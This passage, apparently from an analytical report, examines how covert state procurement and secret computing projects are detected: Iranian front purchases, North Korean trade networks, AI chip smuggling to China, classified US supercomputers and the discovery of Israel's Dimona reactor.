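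The center placed many orders in the name of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which gave suppliers an educational reason for the purchases. In 1991 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the university and later Iran's foreign minister, signed a letter assuring a European supplier that the goods were for teaching and student research.

This cover often failed when payment was due. Sharif's purchasing department would send the first order, but later messages about payment named the center and its director, Sayyed Abbas Shahmoradi. When the supplier with Salehi's letter could not collect its money from the Frankfurt branch of Bank Sepah, the branch sent its questions to the center's telex number, not the university's.

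The message numbers were another clue. Two inquiries about radiation instruments came from Sharif's telex number but had reference numbers in the center's usual format, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *The Telexes*. Israel Defense's *Unmasking Iran's "Research Institute"* explains that one digit in each reference number stood for a department. Analysts could therefore work out part of the center's structure from its purchase inquiries. Department 2, for example, dealt with gas centrifuges.

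Analysts could also follow Shahmoradi. He had bought equipment for an Iranian missile organization, and he kept using some of the same trading companies in his work at the center.

Iran denied that the center had used Sharif as a front. ZNetwork's *Misreading Iran's Intentions* objects that the goods also had non-nuclear uses, and that intelligence agencies became suspicious mainly because they knew the center had military contracts. That is reasonable, because a military customer makes any ambiguous purchase look more suspicious. But one inquiry in Sharif's name stated or implied that the items were for uranium enrichment, and the supplier refused to quote a price for fear of breaking export laws. The telexes are better evidence of who was buying than of what Iran intended to build.

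In 1993 the press reported that Sharif was buying for a secret centrifuge program, and the center began using the university's name less. Albright and Brannan found that the center also placed orders in the names of a second university and Kala Naft, an oil and gas purchasing company that Britain and Japan sanctioned about ten years later.

### A few firms in Dandong

North Korea's buyers hid among the Chinese companies that traded with their country lawfully. Thompson (2017) used trade records to count these companies in *Risky Business*, a report for the nonprofit research group C4ADS. China accounted for about 85 percent of North Korea's total trade, but only 5,233 Chinese companies had traded with North Korea between 2013 and 2016, so investigators had a fairly short list to search. By comparison, 67,163 Chinese companies exported to South Korea in 2016 alone. The ten largest importers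 of North Korean goods handled just under 30 percent of that trade in 2016.

One of the largest traders was Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, in a Chinese city on the North Korean border. It did more than $500 million of business with North Korea in five years. US prosecutors said it also made payments for a sanctioned North Korean bank, using at least 22 companies to move nearly $75 million through the US financial system. The money seemed to other banks to come from firms in places such as Hong Kong and the Seychelles. Hongxiang and the North Korean bank also kept matching ledgers, which probably let them settle customers' accounts without sending money across the border, so even a complete set of bank records would not have shown those settlements.

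Thompson found another group of companies by searching the trade data for customs codes that could cover missile parts. The largest exporter of such goods in his sample had sent North Korea $790,000 of radio navigation equipment in June 2016. The customs code for this equipment covers navigation systems for vehicles and possibly guidance devices for missiles. A Chinese businessman, Sun Sidong, owned 97 percent of the exporter. Company and shipping records showed that another of Sun's companies had owned a ship, the *Jie Shun*, until 2014. Egypt seized the ship in August 2016, carrying 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under 2,300 tons of iron ore.

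In the Chinese company register, Sun's exporting company gave an email address that only three other companies used. One was also Sun's, and the other two belonged to Chi Yupeng, whose metals company handled about 9 percent of all North Korean exports to China in 2016. Thompson warns that the shared address does not prove collusion. A bookkeeper who filed reports for both men could also explain it.

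### From records to a network

Network analysis makes this kind of search more systematic. The analyst starts by collecting customs data, which can show who shipped what to whom, and company registers, which name owners and directors. The analyst also collects payment records, but these are the hardest to get, and Thompson often had none that could confirm a suspicious transaction.

The analyst then decides which records refer to the same person or company. Matching errors create false connections or hide real ones.

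After resolving the identities, the analyst draws each person or company as a node and each connection as a link. The analyst should label and date each link, because a shared director in 2015 means something different from a shipment in 2025.

Two scores help the analyst decide which nodes to examine first. A node's degree is the number of other nodes it has direct links to. If aᵥᵤ is 1 when nodes v and u have a link and 0 when they do not, then

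degree(v) = Σ aᵥᵤ

where the sum covers every other node u. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

betweenness(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

The sum covers every pair of nodes s and t other than v. Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes between s and t, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those routes that pass through v.

Suppose companies A, B and C are in one country and all do business with each other. Chip dealers E, F and G are in another country and also trade among themselves. A broker, D, buys from E and sells to C. There are no other links.

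| Node | Direct links | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 | 0 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 0 |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 8 |
| D (broker) | C, E | 2 | 9 |
| E | D, F, G | 3 | 8 |
| F | E, G | 2 | 0 |
| G | E, F | 2 | 0 |

The broker, D, has a betweenness of 9 because each of the three companies can reach each of the three dealers only through it. An analyst who ranked the nodes by degree would look at C and E before D.

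Missing records can distort the scores, and buyers try hardest to hide direct purchases. Suppose A also buys directly from F, but the analyst has no record of it. Adding that link would lower D's betweenness from 9 to 2 and raise A's and F's from 0 to 4 each, the highest in the network.

Results also depend on what the analyst counts. Thompson looked at shares of trade and found a centralized system. Dobyns, Kroll and Nakazono (2018), in *Soprano State Subterfuge*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, mapped 147 ships, 161 people and 432 organizations from UN reports and US sanctions lists, and found a dispersed and fragmented network. The ten most influential organizations were financial institutions, by a measure that gives more weight to links with well-connected nodes. The two findings are compatible, since a few trading firms can handle much of the money in a network with hundreds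 of other members. But Dobyns and colleagues used only English-language sources and had no company records or cargo manifests, so some of the fragmentation may come from links they could not see.

A high betweenness score is a reason to investigate a company, not evidence of guilt, because an ordinary freight firm also scores high by serving many customers who don't know each other. The analyst then has to check whether the company has staff and premises, whether the goods suit its business and whether it could use as much as it buys.

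### What banks notice

Banks see payments that most outside analysts cannot. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards for how countries and banks should prevent money laundering and proliferation financing, which is the funding of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them.

FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) explains how these schemes work. Recommendation 7 of FATF's standards requires countries to enforce the UN Security Council's financial sanctions against proliferation. Since 2020, FATF has also expected countries and financial institutions to assess and reduce the risk of someone breaching or evading these sanctions.

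Most countries poorly enforce financial sanctions against weapons proliferation. By April 2025, assessors had reviewed 194 members of FATF and its regional partner bodies. Only 26 fully complied with Recommendation 7, which requires these sanctions, and 16 percent enforced them with high or substantial effectiveness. That share was 45 percent among FATF's own members and 10 percent among members of the regional bodies.

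These ratings apply to countries and don't measure how many illicit payments their banks catch. FATF says there is no agreed estimate of how much money supports proliferation, so nobody can calculate the share that banks detect. The available evidence is discouraging, though much of it is several years old. In 2018 Togzhan Kassenova of the Carnegie Endowment asked a major bank's risk manager about detecting illicit transactions, and the manager replied, "We only catch the dumb ones." Kassenova considers proliferation financing even harder to detect than money laundering.

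One reason is that most banks only compare customers' names with sanctions lists, so an intermediary that is not on a list passes the check. According to the US think tank CNAS, regulators generally require nothing more, and the goods are mostly standard industrial items that would not attract attention. The Association of Certified Sanctions Specialists (2017) pointed out that the US form for reporting suspicious activity had no box for proliferation financing. A survey of the financial industry by the British think tank RUSI and a professional association found that few banks consulted the UN's expert reports on North Korea, which name many of the companies involved.

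Banks sometimes stop a payment, but a network can learn from this which names to keep out of future payments. In July 2013, Wells Fargo cancelled a transfer of $41,560 to V-Star Ships, a company that belonged to a man later involved with the *Jie Shun*. Six days afterward, authorities at the Panama Canal seized a different ship, which was carrying Cuban weapons to North Korea. An email sent after the cancellation asked for no more transfers involving V-Star or Cuba, "so as to avoid being blacklisted".

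A covert AI project would give banks even less to look for, because buying AI chips does not count as proliferation financing under FATF's definition unless the money supports one of the weapons it covers. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, RUSI's Arnold (2026) recommends "compute-KYC", which would extend banks' know-your-customer checks to computing. He also warns that evaders could use AI to produce false documents faster than today's manual and rules-based checks can handle.

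### Following Nvidia chips to China

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) applied network tracing to restricted Nvidia chips, using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records.

In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million. At $45,000 per H100, the price implied by Berg and Ho's figures, that would buy about 300, far too few to train a frontier model.

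All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) describes a similar trail. Trade records from 2024 showed Etron Vietnam Technologies shipping 24 A100s to a firm in Hong Kong. An electronics trade association connected Etron Vietnam with a website belonging to Etron Global, a Chinese company. All Eyes on Wagner traced six shipments, worth $642,060 in all, to two Chinese companies.

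C4ADS also looked for the final buyers in Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. The chips were often one item in a much larger contract, and many of the sellers were regional resellers not authorized by Nvidia.

According to C4ADS, most of these buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry, but some of the ties are loose. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists a state communications institute that bought four A100s. It also lists Shanghai Maritime University, which had issued a tender, but not yet awarded a contract, for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university's tie to the defense industry is that it has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defense manufacturer.

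*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) provides more direct evidence of military buying. Costello analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions, including PLA units, defense universities and shell companies. Some records described servers as "domestic" although they contained American chips. Costello works for WireScreen, which sells company data and so benefits from interest in such networks. C4ADS used WireScreen's data for some of its findings, so the two studies are not fully independent.

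### Megaspeed's missing chips

The third case in *Covert Compute* is far larger than the university purchases and the 50 shipments. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership through a network of companies to people who, it says, may have ties to China.

A letter from Senator Cotton's office in October 2025 had already described a report that Megaspeed's offices in Singapore and Malaysia were nearly empty and that chips were still in boxes at a Malaysian data center. Employees said they rarely saw the executives, who were mostly in China. Megaspeed had bought chips through a subsidiary of Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

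US officials also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites Nvidia's count of about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, compared with at least 136,000 imported. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

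This gap is stronger evidence of diversion than the ownership trail, because a Chinese owner might still keep all the chips in Malaysia. But the missing chips could be in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not count, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. Singapore has confirmed an investigation. Nvidia denies that Megaspeed has any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

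The same check on capacity matters in a US criminal case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a company that could not have stored or used that many. According to the indictment, at least $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025.

### How many chips get through

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) draws on cases like these to estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Its model covers small purchases through shell companies and large ones by cloud providers that act as fronts. The researchers also found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. These implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

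Epoch AI compares CNAS's result with its own and with one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk. These are the figures in H100 equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as the number of H100s with the same computing capacity:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
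| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The rough agreement between the last two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false allegations and up for undetected cases. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell.

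The cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 89 percent of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases, so the first estimate would change a lot if either allegation proved wrong. It depends just as much on the detection rate. If investigators have correctly identified 150,000 smuggled H100 equivalents and they detect 25 percent of smuggling, the true total is 600,000. The total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 percent and about 190,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI uses 25 percent as its median, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

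Even so, smuggling has probably supplied a lot of China's compute, about a third of the total by Epoch AI's median estimate. A covert cluster of 20,000 H100s would need only 3 percent of the smuggled chips, and its sponsor could buy them from the same dealers as other buyers. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and many of the buyers are probably ordinary companies that want better hardware. Evidence that a firm owns smuggled chips is therefore weak evidence of a covert project.

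### Purchases that leave no foreign trail

A project that uses Chinese-made chips may not need a foreign supplier. It would not appear in Southeast Asian customs data or in an estimate of smuggling, however large it was.

Firms can also avoid shipping chips by renting them abroad. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* reports that Chinese firms such as ByteDance have used overseas chips through cloud companies. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimate, and they were generally legal when it published the estimate in April 2026. Customs records could show that a cloud company imported the chips, but only the company's own records would show who rented them.

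C4ADS could count only chips that the available documents mentioned by name, so its totals almost certainly understate the trade. If Chinese officials told buyers to leave out the model number, the count would fall even if purchases stayed the same. China has already restricted foreign access to company registers and procurement notices, so Thompson would have more trouble finding Sun Sidong's email address today. A domestic purchase may leave only records that the state can close, but a purchase from abroad also leaves records that China does not control, such as Vietnam's customs data or an American supplier's invoices.

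## Classified supercomputers at US national laboratories

The US government can buy chips openly and still hide what it does with them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has some of the world's fastest computers at its laboratories in Livermore, California, and Los Alamos, New Mexico. The location, builder and speed of these machines are public, but most of what they calculate is secret.

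### From open science to a closed network

A weapons laboratory usually introduces a new supercomputer in public. The government announces the contract, the manufacturer installs the machine, and scientists spend some months testing it on unclassified problems. Technicians then move it from the open network to one that only people with security clearances can use.

Livermore's El Capitan went through each of these steps. The Energy Department announced the $600 million contract in 2019, and news sites such as Oak Ridge Today covered it. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) gives the later dates. The manufacturer delivered the computing hardware between March and May 2024, and the first scientists began using it over an unclassified network that summer. Livermore accepted the finished machine in October and moved it to the classified network in March 2025.

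Salem (2024) reported in *Wrap up* that officials had openly told journalists the date of the switch three months ahead, during a press tour. In January the laboratory let a ServeTheHome reporter walk around inside the machine with his phone, which it normally forbids (*They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer*, 2025). Unlike China, which did not enter its own exascale computers in the TOP500 ranking, the United States entered El Capitan, which held first place until June 2026.

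Outsiders learned a lot about what El Capitan could do during its open period. *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), an article in Livermore's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*, put its peak speed at 2.79 exaflops, more than 22 times that of its predecessor, Sierra. In one test, a simulation of mixing fluids ran four times faster on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes than on 4,096 of Sierra's.

The government has published much less about El Capitan's work since March 2025. NNSA's *ASC newsletter* (2025) mentions fast simulations for the annual assessment of the nuclear stockpile but not their results. Livermore had moved an earlier machine, Sequoia, to classified work in the same way, according to *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*.

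Los Alamos followed the same order with Venado, a smaller machine designed for AI. It opened in April 2024, and researchers used it for a year to study subjects such as astrophysics and new materials. A laboratory official said the plan had "always been to move it to the secure network", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

In January 2025, before Venado moved to the classified network, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that OpenAI would install its reasoning models on the machine. The laboratory also announced that by late August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on that network for researchers from all the weapons laboratories. Outsiders therefore know which model the weapons scientists had and which chips it ran on, but not what they asked it.

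| | El Capitan | Venado |
|---|---|---|
| Main chips | 43,808 AMD MI300A | 2,560 Nvidia GH200 |
| Approximate H100 equivalents | 43,000 | 2,600 |
| Power | About 30 megawatts | Under 2 megawatts |
| First unclassified use | Mid-2024 | April 2024 |
| Move to classified network | March 2025 | 2025 |

The chip counts come from a trade article, *Aires Tide Designed with AI, Supercomputers, and 3D Printing*, and the power figures from the TOP500 ranking. The conversion to H100s uses the manufacturers' speed ratings for the arithmetic common in AI training. The government sometimes publicizes work done on these machines. According to the same article, engineers used both machines to design Aires Tide, a hypersonic test vehicle, which the NNSA announced after a flight test in May 2026.

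Venado is far too small to train a frontier model, but El Capitan could train one that was near the frontier in 2024. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model that year. AMD rates each of El Capitan's chips at about 981 trillion operations a second. If a training run reached 35 percent of that speed, it would take

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (43,808 × 981 × 10¹² × 0.35) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

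or about 29 days. A run ten times larger would take most of a year. Nothing suggests that Livermore has done this, and the weapons scientists waiting for their simulations would have noticed. But an outsider probably would not, because training a model and simulating a warhead both keep the chips busy and the power consumption high.

### Computers that the NSA did not announce

The NSA is more secretive about its computers than the weapons laboratories are, but it has not always hidden the buildings. An intelligence official introduced its data center in Bluffdale, Utah, at a press conference in 2009, and the agency's deputy director broke ground in January 2011. Schneier's *NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah* lists items from congressional spending records, including $6.8 million for a security fence. Planning documents gave the site's power demand as 65 megawatts.

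The government would not explain in detail what the Utah center was for. In March 2012, Bamford reported in the Wired article *Utah Data Center* (2012) that the NSA would store intercepted messages there and use them to break codes. The agency responded with a short statement and would not vouch for the details, according to Deseret News' *National Security Agency not vouching for details about its Utah spy center* (2012). Bamford relied on unnamed officials for the claim about code-breaking. His main named source, William Binney, had left the NSA in 2001, long before anyone planned the building.

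Bamford also described a secret NSA supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. He told IRE, an association of investigative journalists, that he was the first to reveal it. Oak Ridge already had a public supercomputer, Jaguar, which was the world's fastest in 2009. A former intelligence official told Bamford that the NSA had built a faster machine for code-breaking in another building at the laboratory. Only four people from each congressional intelligence committee supposedly knew about the breakthrough.

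The evidence for the building is fairly good. Bamford gave its number (5300), cost ($41 million) and floor area, details that others could check, and three people described the program to him. The evidence for the machine's speed is weaker because it comes from former officials who may have wanted to impress him, and Bamford could only suppose that the design resembled Jaguar's. His sources also thought the agency was close to breaking a widely used encryption standard, but no public evidence since then shows that it did.

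According to Bamford, the NSA wanted to build a much larger computer at Oak Ridge that would eventually use about 200 megawatts. A 2009 presentation to Energy Department employees described plans for an "unassuming facility with limited view from roads".

Classifying a computer does not eliminate the paperwork for its power supply, and at Oak Ridge this paperwork later confirmed that the laboratory had a secret computer that needed a lot of electricity. The Department of Energy's *Easement to TVA for Bethel Valley Substation and Transmission Line Feeds* (2014), an environmental form that officials signed in September 2013, gave a power company about 15 acres for a 161-kilovolt substation to supply a computer "being utilized for national security purposes". The form does not name the agency that owned the computer or give its speed.

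Oak Ridge National Laboratory has since advertised plans for another secret computing building. *Government Computing Facility*, an undated flyer on the laboratory's small-business website, gives the building's number, its valley, its size of about 329,000 square feet and its planned 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. Contractors would need these details to bid for the work. The flyer calls the building a "strategic partnership project", the Energy Department's term for work that a laboratory does for an outside customer, but does not name the customer.

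The design of a secret computer can also leak even when the building that houses it remains unknown. The Intercept's *NYU Accidentally Exposed Military Code-Breaking Computer Project to Entire Internet* (2017) reports that in December 2016 a security researcher found hundreds of pages about a code-breaking computer called WindsorGreen on an unprotected New York University server. The university, IBM and the Defense Department had worked on the machine together. The researcher found the documents using a search engine for internet-connected devices, and he didn't need a password to open them.

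The documents are strong evidence that IBM designed WindsorGreen. They contain processor diagrams and mathematical proofs, and independent experts who read them thought that only code-breaking could justify such a machine. But the documents do not name the NSA, so the reporters inferred its role from the machine's purpose and from files Edward Snowden leaked, one of which described an apparent predecessor as a joint NSA and IBM project. The documents end in 2012, and WindsorGreen could not have been ready before 2014, so they do not show that anyone finished it.

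IBM expected WindsorGreen's chip to do at least twice the work of the previous one and hoped to halve its power use. Together, these changes would let the chip do at least four times as much work per watt, so an observer who knew only the machine's electricity supply could badly underestimate its computing power. WindsorGreen would still have been useless for training a language model, because its chips could do only one kind of task well.

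Governments have kept some computers secret for decades. Britain's codebreakers used machines called Colossus from 1944 to read German messages, but the government did not admit the machines had existed until the 1970s and released the main technical report only in 2000. The NSA now displays some of its retired Cray supercomputers in a museum, which reveals little about the messages they decoded. According to NSA's *The extraordinary versatility and efficiency of electronic computers*, one Cray that the agency used from 1983 to 1993 was arguably the most powerful computer in the world when it arrived.

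### Commercial models and clouds

A government can also do secret AI work in a company's data center. Amazon opened a cloud region (a group of connected data centers) for top-secret American work in 2014, with separate regions for less sensitive material. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the spy agencies for which the White House requested $9 billion of chips rely mainly on Amazon's cloud for classified AI.

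Amazon, like the laboratories, has announced its expansion plans publicly. In November 2025 it said it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its top-secret, secret and unclassified government regions. It did not say how much of this each region would get, so any of the new buildings could serve intelligence agencies or civilian ones.

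Officials also publicize some of the agreements that bring frontier models to classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the Defense Department's May deals with eight AI companies a "historic step". It is harder to learn which agency uses which model. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the NSA did not respond to questions.

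In August the NSA's deputy director said publicly that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He did not name the companies in the government's voluntary testing program. His statement makes the Axios report more plausible but does not confirm it.

The weapons laboratories also want to train their own models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia trained together without sharing their data. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own files. Software then averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back to each laboratory for another round. The NNSA hopes to use this method with classified data. The prototype shows how several known sites can work on one model without moving chips or files.

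### How they compare with the largest AI sites

El Capitan, still the fastest American machine in the TOP500 ranking, uses about 30 megawatts. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That is roughly 30 times El Capitan's power, although the two figures may not count cooling in the same way. Even at 100 megawatts, the planned building at Oak Ridge would have only about a tenth of Colossus 2's power. Amazon's planned expansion would have more total power than Colossus 2, but it will be spread over several regions.

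The government has kept announcing new laboratory machines. In June 2026 Livermore began using Lynx, which will do some classified work (Nextgov/FCW, *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*, 2026). In July the Department of Energy gave details of two computers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, both with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips (*NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners*, 2026). They should be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028 (Bennet, *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, 2026), so foreign governments have at least several months' notice of the first.

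These cases are poor evidence that a state could build a frontier-scale AI site without anyone noticing. The laboratories announced most of their machines, and even the secret computer at Oak Ridge needed a substation that appeared in public records. But the cases cannot rule out a hidden site, because they include only sites that have been found.

The laboratories' classified supercomputers are much better evidence that a state can do secret work at a publicly known site. If the owner of a data center the size of Colossus 2 secretly gave 5 percent of its capacity to a government customer, the customer would get about 47 megawatts, more than El Capitan uses, and satellite images would show no new building.

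## Israel's Dimona reactor: a cover story tested by aerial photographs

When Israel built a reactor near the desert town of Dimona in the late 1950s, it tried to hide both the buildings and the work inside them, whereas the US weapons laboratories hide only their work. The reactor could make plutonium for bombs, and Israel wanted above all to keep it secret from the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and might have pressed Israel's suppliers to withdraw.

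### A reactor from France and heavy water from Norway

*The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) tells much of the story from declassified American files. In 1955 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion asked Shimon Peres, a young defense official, to find out how Israel could build a nuclear weapons program. Israel first asked the United States for a 10-megawatt reactor, but gave up when American officials insisted on strict controls. France was more willing, and in October 1957 Peres signed a secret agreement for a large reactor like France's plutonium-producing reactor at Marcoule.

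A bomb program also needs a reprocessing plant, which separates the plutonium from the used fuel. Israel bought one from the French company Saint-Gobain in a separate deal, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020). In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) call this plant a "secret within a secret". It extended six stories underground, and very few people in Israel or France knew about it.

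The reactor also needed heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. In February 1959 Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons. Norway had earlier sold this water to Britain, which no longer needed it and shipped it straight to Israel. Because of this route, the Norwegian seller did not have to apply for an export license, so one of the usual records of such a sale never existed.

Israel meanwhile accepted a tiny American research reactor and built it openly at Soreq, near Tel Aviv. The Soreq reactor gave Israeli scientists an innocent reason to talk about reactors.

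### A textile plant, a weather station and a university

Construction at Dimona began in early 1958. In September 1960, during a helicopter tour, someone in the American ambassador's party asked about the large building site below. Their host, Treasury official Addy Cohen, replied that it was a textile plant. When diplomats asked him about this answer in December, he said "that was our story at the time". In 2015 he told Avner Cohen and William Burr that he had made it up on the spot. Dimona did have a textile plant, so the story was not absurd.

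Other officials gave other explanations. In January 1961 Murat Williams, who had just left his post as the embassy's second-ranking diplomat, listed them: metallurgical research, a meteorological installation and part of a new university. A visiting American professor heard that the site was an agricultural experiment station. One Israeli official told an American colleague that it was a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché. Each civilian story was plausible by itself. Together they would have raised suspicion, but Williams compiled his list only after the secret was out.

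### From the first photographs to the public statement

American spy planes may have found Dimona almost at once. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, recalled decades later that a U-2 had photographed the excavation in 1958 and that analysts thought it was probably a nuclear site. By his account, the center's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and neither man reacted. Cohen and Burr point out that no released government record confirms this.

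The earliest declassified American document that mentions the reactor dates from August 1960. An employee of the company that had supplied the Soreq reactor told the US embassy he had heard from an Israeli oil executive that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near the city of Beersheba. The CIA drew up questions, which the State Department sent to its embassies in October with only routine priority. A French official in Paris flatly denied that his country's atomic energy commission was helping Israel build a power reactor. The denial was literally true, because the Dimona reactor was not meant to generate electricity.

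British and American military attachés then photographed the site, and their pictures clearly showed a reactor dome, which a textile plant would not have. In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, visited Israel to advise on nuclear education. He noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects required. At one institute, someone mentioned plans to work with gram quantities of plutonium, which upset Gomberg's guide. Gomberg concluded that Israel was secretly building a large reactor and told US officials so on December 1.

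A week later, a Special National Intelligence Estimate stated that Israel was building a reactor complex and that "plutonium production for weapons" was at least one major purpose. The press soon got the story, partly through leaks from Strauss's successor, John McCone. On December 21 Ben-Gurion acknowledged the reactor in parliament but continued to hide its purpose, saying it was for research and "exclusively for peaceful purposes".

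### Why the agencies took so long

The US Intelligence Board asked for an explanation of the delay. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961) blamed poor communication and analysis rather than a lack of evidence. The files that Cohen and Burr published show what happened to the main clues:

| Date | Clue | Who had it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | The head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental reactor" | US embassy and State Department | Analysts assumed he meant Soreq |
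| June 1959 | Norway disclosed the heavy water sale | Middle-ranking staff at the State Department and the AEC | Senior officials and the CIA did not see the memo until December 1960 |
| Mid-1959 | A secret source described a site in the Negev desert | Intelligence agencies | Analysts discounted it because the rest of the report was false |
| August 1960 | The embassy reported a French reactor project | State Department | It took weeks to reach the nuclear experts |

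The clues were more informative when combined. The Soreq reactor used ordinary water, so an analyst who knew about Norway's sale of heavy water would have had good reason to suspect a second reactor. But the people who read the report of the 1958 conversation did not have the Norwegian memo. A clerk had also filed that report under research and development, while a later searcher would have looked under nuclear energy.

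The committee thought the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* points out that the committee's report never mentions the U-2. This omission does not disprove Brugioni's account, because the report had a fairly low classification and may have left out the most sensitive sources.

Some people who knew the agencies gave a less innocent explanation. John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv from 1964 to 1968, strongly believed that American officials sympathetic to Israel had withheld information. If he or Brugioni was right, some of the people who found the reactor kept quiet, so the delay is weaker evidence that Israel hid it well.

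### What a photograph could not settle

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Israeli Reactor Site* (1960), an intelligence report dated December 9, describes what observers could see: two construction areas about 1,500 feet apart, a dome, and power lines that looked too large for a small research reactor. The AEC's analysts could not tell whether a tall cylinder was an exhaust stack or a water tank. A stack would suggest an air-cooled reactor for making plutonium, while a tank would point to a different design. They considered four possibilities:

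| Type of reactor | Heat output (megawatts) | Plutonium per year (kilograms) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite, air-cooled | 100 | 30 |
| Heavy water, for power and plutonium | 100 | 30 |
| Graphite, gas-cooled | 200–300 | 60–90 |
| Heavy water, for research | 15 | 4 |

US agencies later estimated that 12 kilograms might be enough for two test devices. At 6 kilograms per bomb, the low end of the AEC's range was enough for less than one bomb a year and the high end was enough for 15.

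The AEC thought the 100-megawatt heavy-water reactor was the most likely possibility. It knew of the Norwegian sale from reports and of France's part in the project from other sources, not from photographs. It suspected a weapons purpose mainly because of the secrecy. Israel's cover stories had kept outsiders away from the site, but once the Americans knew it was a reactor, the same stories made a peaceful explanation harder to believe.

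Spending was a poor indicator of the Dimona project. Secretary of State Christian Herter put the reactor's cost at $40 million to $80 million, while Eisenhower spoke of $100 million to $200 million and said nobody knew where Israel had obtained the money. The French foreign minister told Herter he assumed it had come from the United States, which Herter took to mean that Israel had diverted American aid or private donations. The US government had not noticed the spending in time, even though it gave the aid.

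### Eight visits

American scientists first visited Dimona in May 1961. President Kennedy pressed Israel to accept regular visits. Cohen and Burr count eight visits between 1961 and 1969, while the 2020 account gives nine. Israeli hosts told the visitors that Dimona was a training center to prepare Israel for nuclear power. Before each visit, the staff spent weeks camouflaging parts of the site to fit this story.

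The American visitors looked for a reprocessing plant and found none. In 1964 a team spent about 11 hours at Dimona and believed it had inspected every significant facility. In 1965 the Americans wanted two days but got one. Dimona's director told the 1965 team that the used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel never sent any back. Israel finished the underground reprocessing plant in 1965 and began producing weapons-grade plutonium in 1966.

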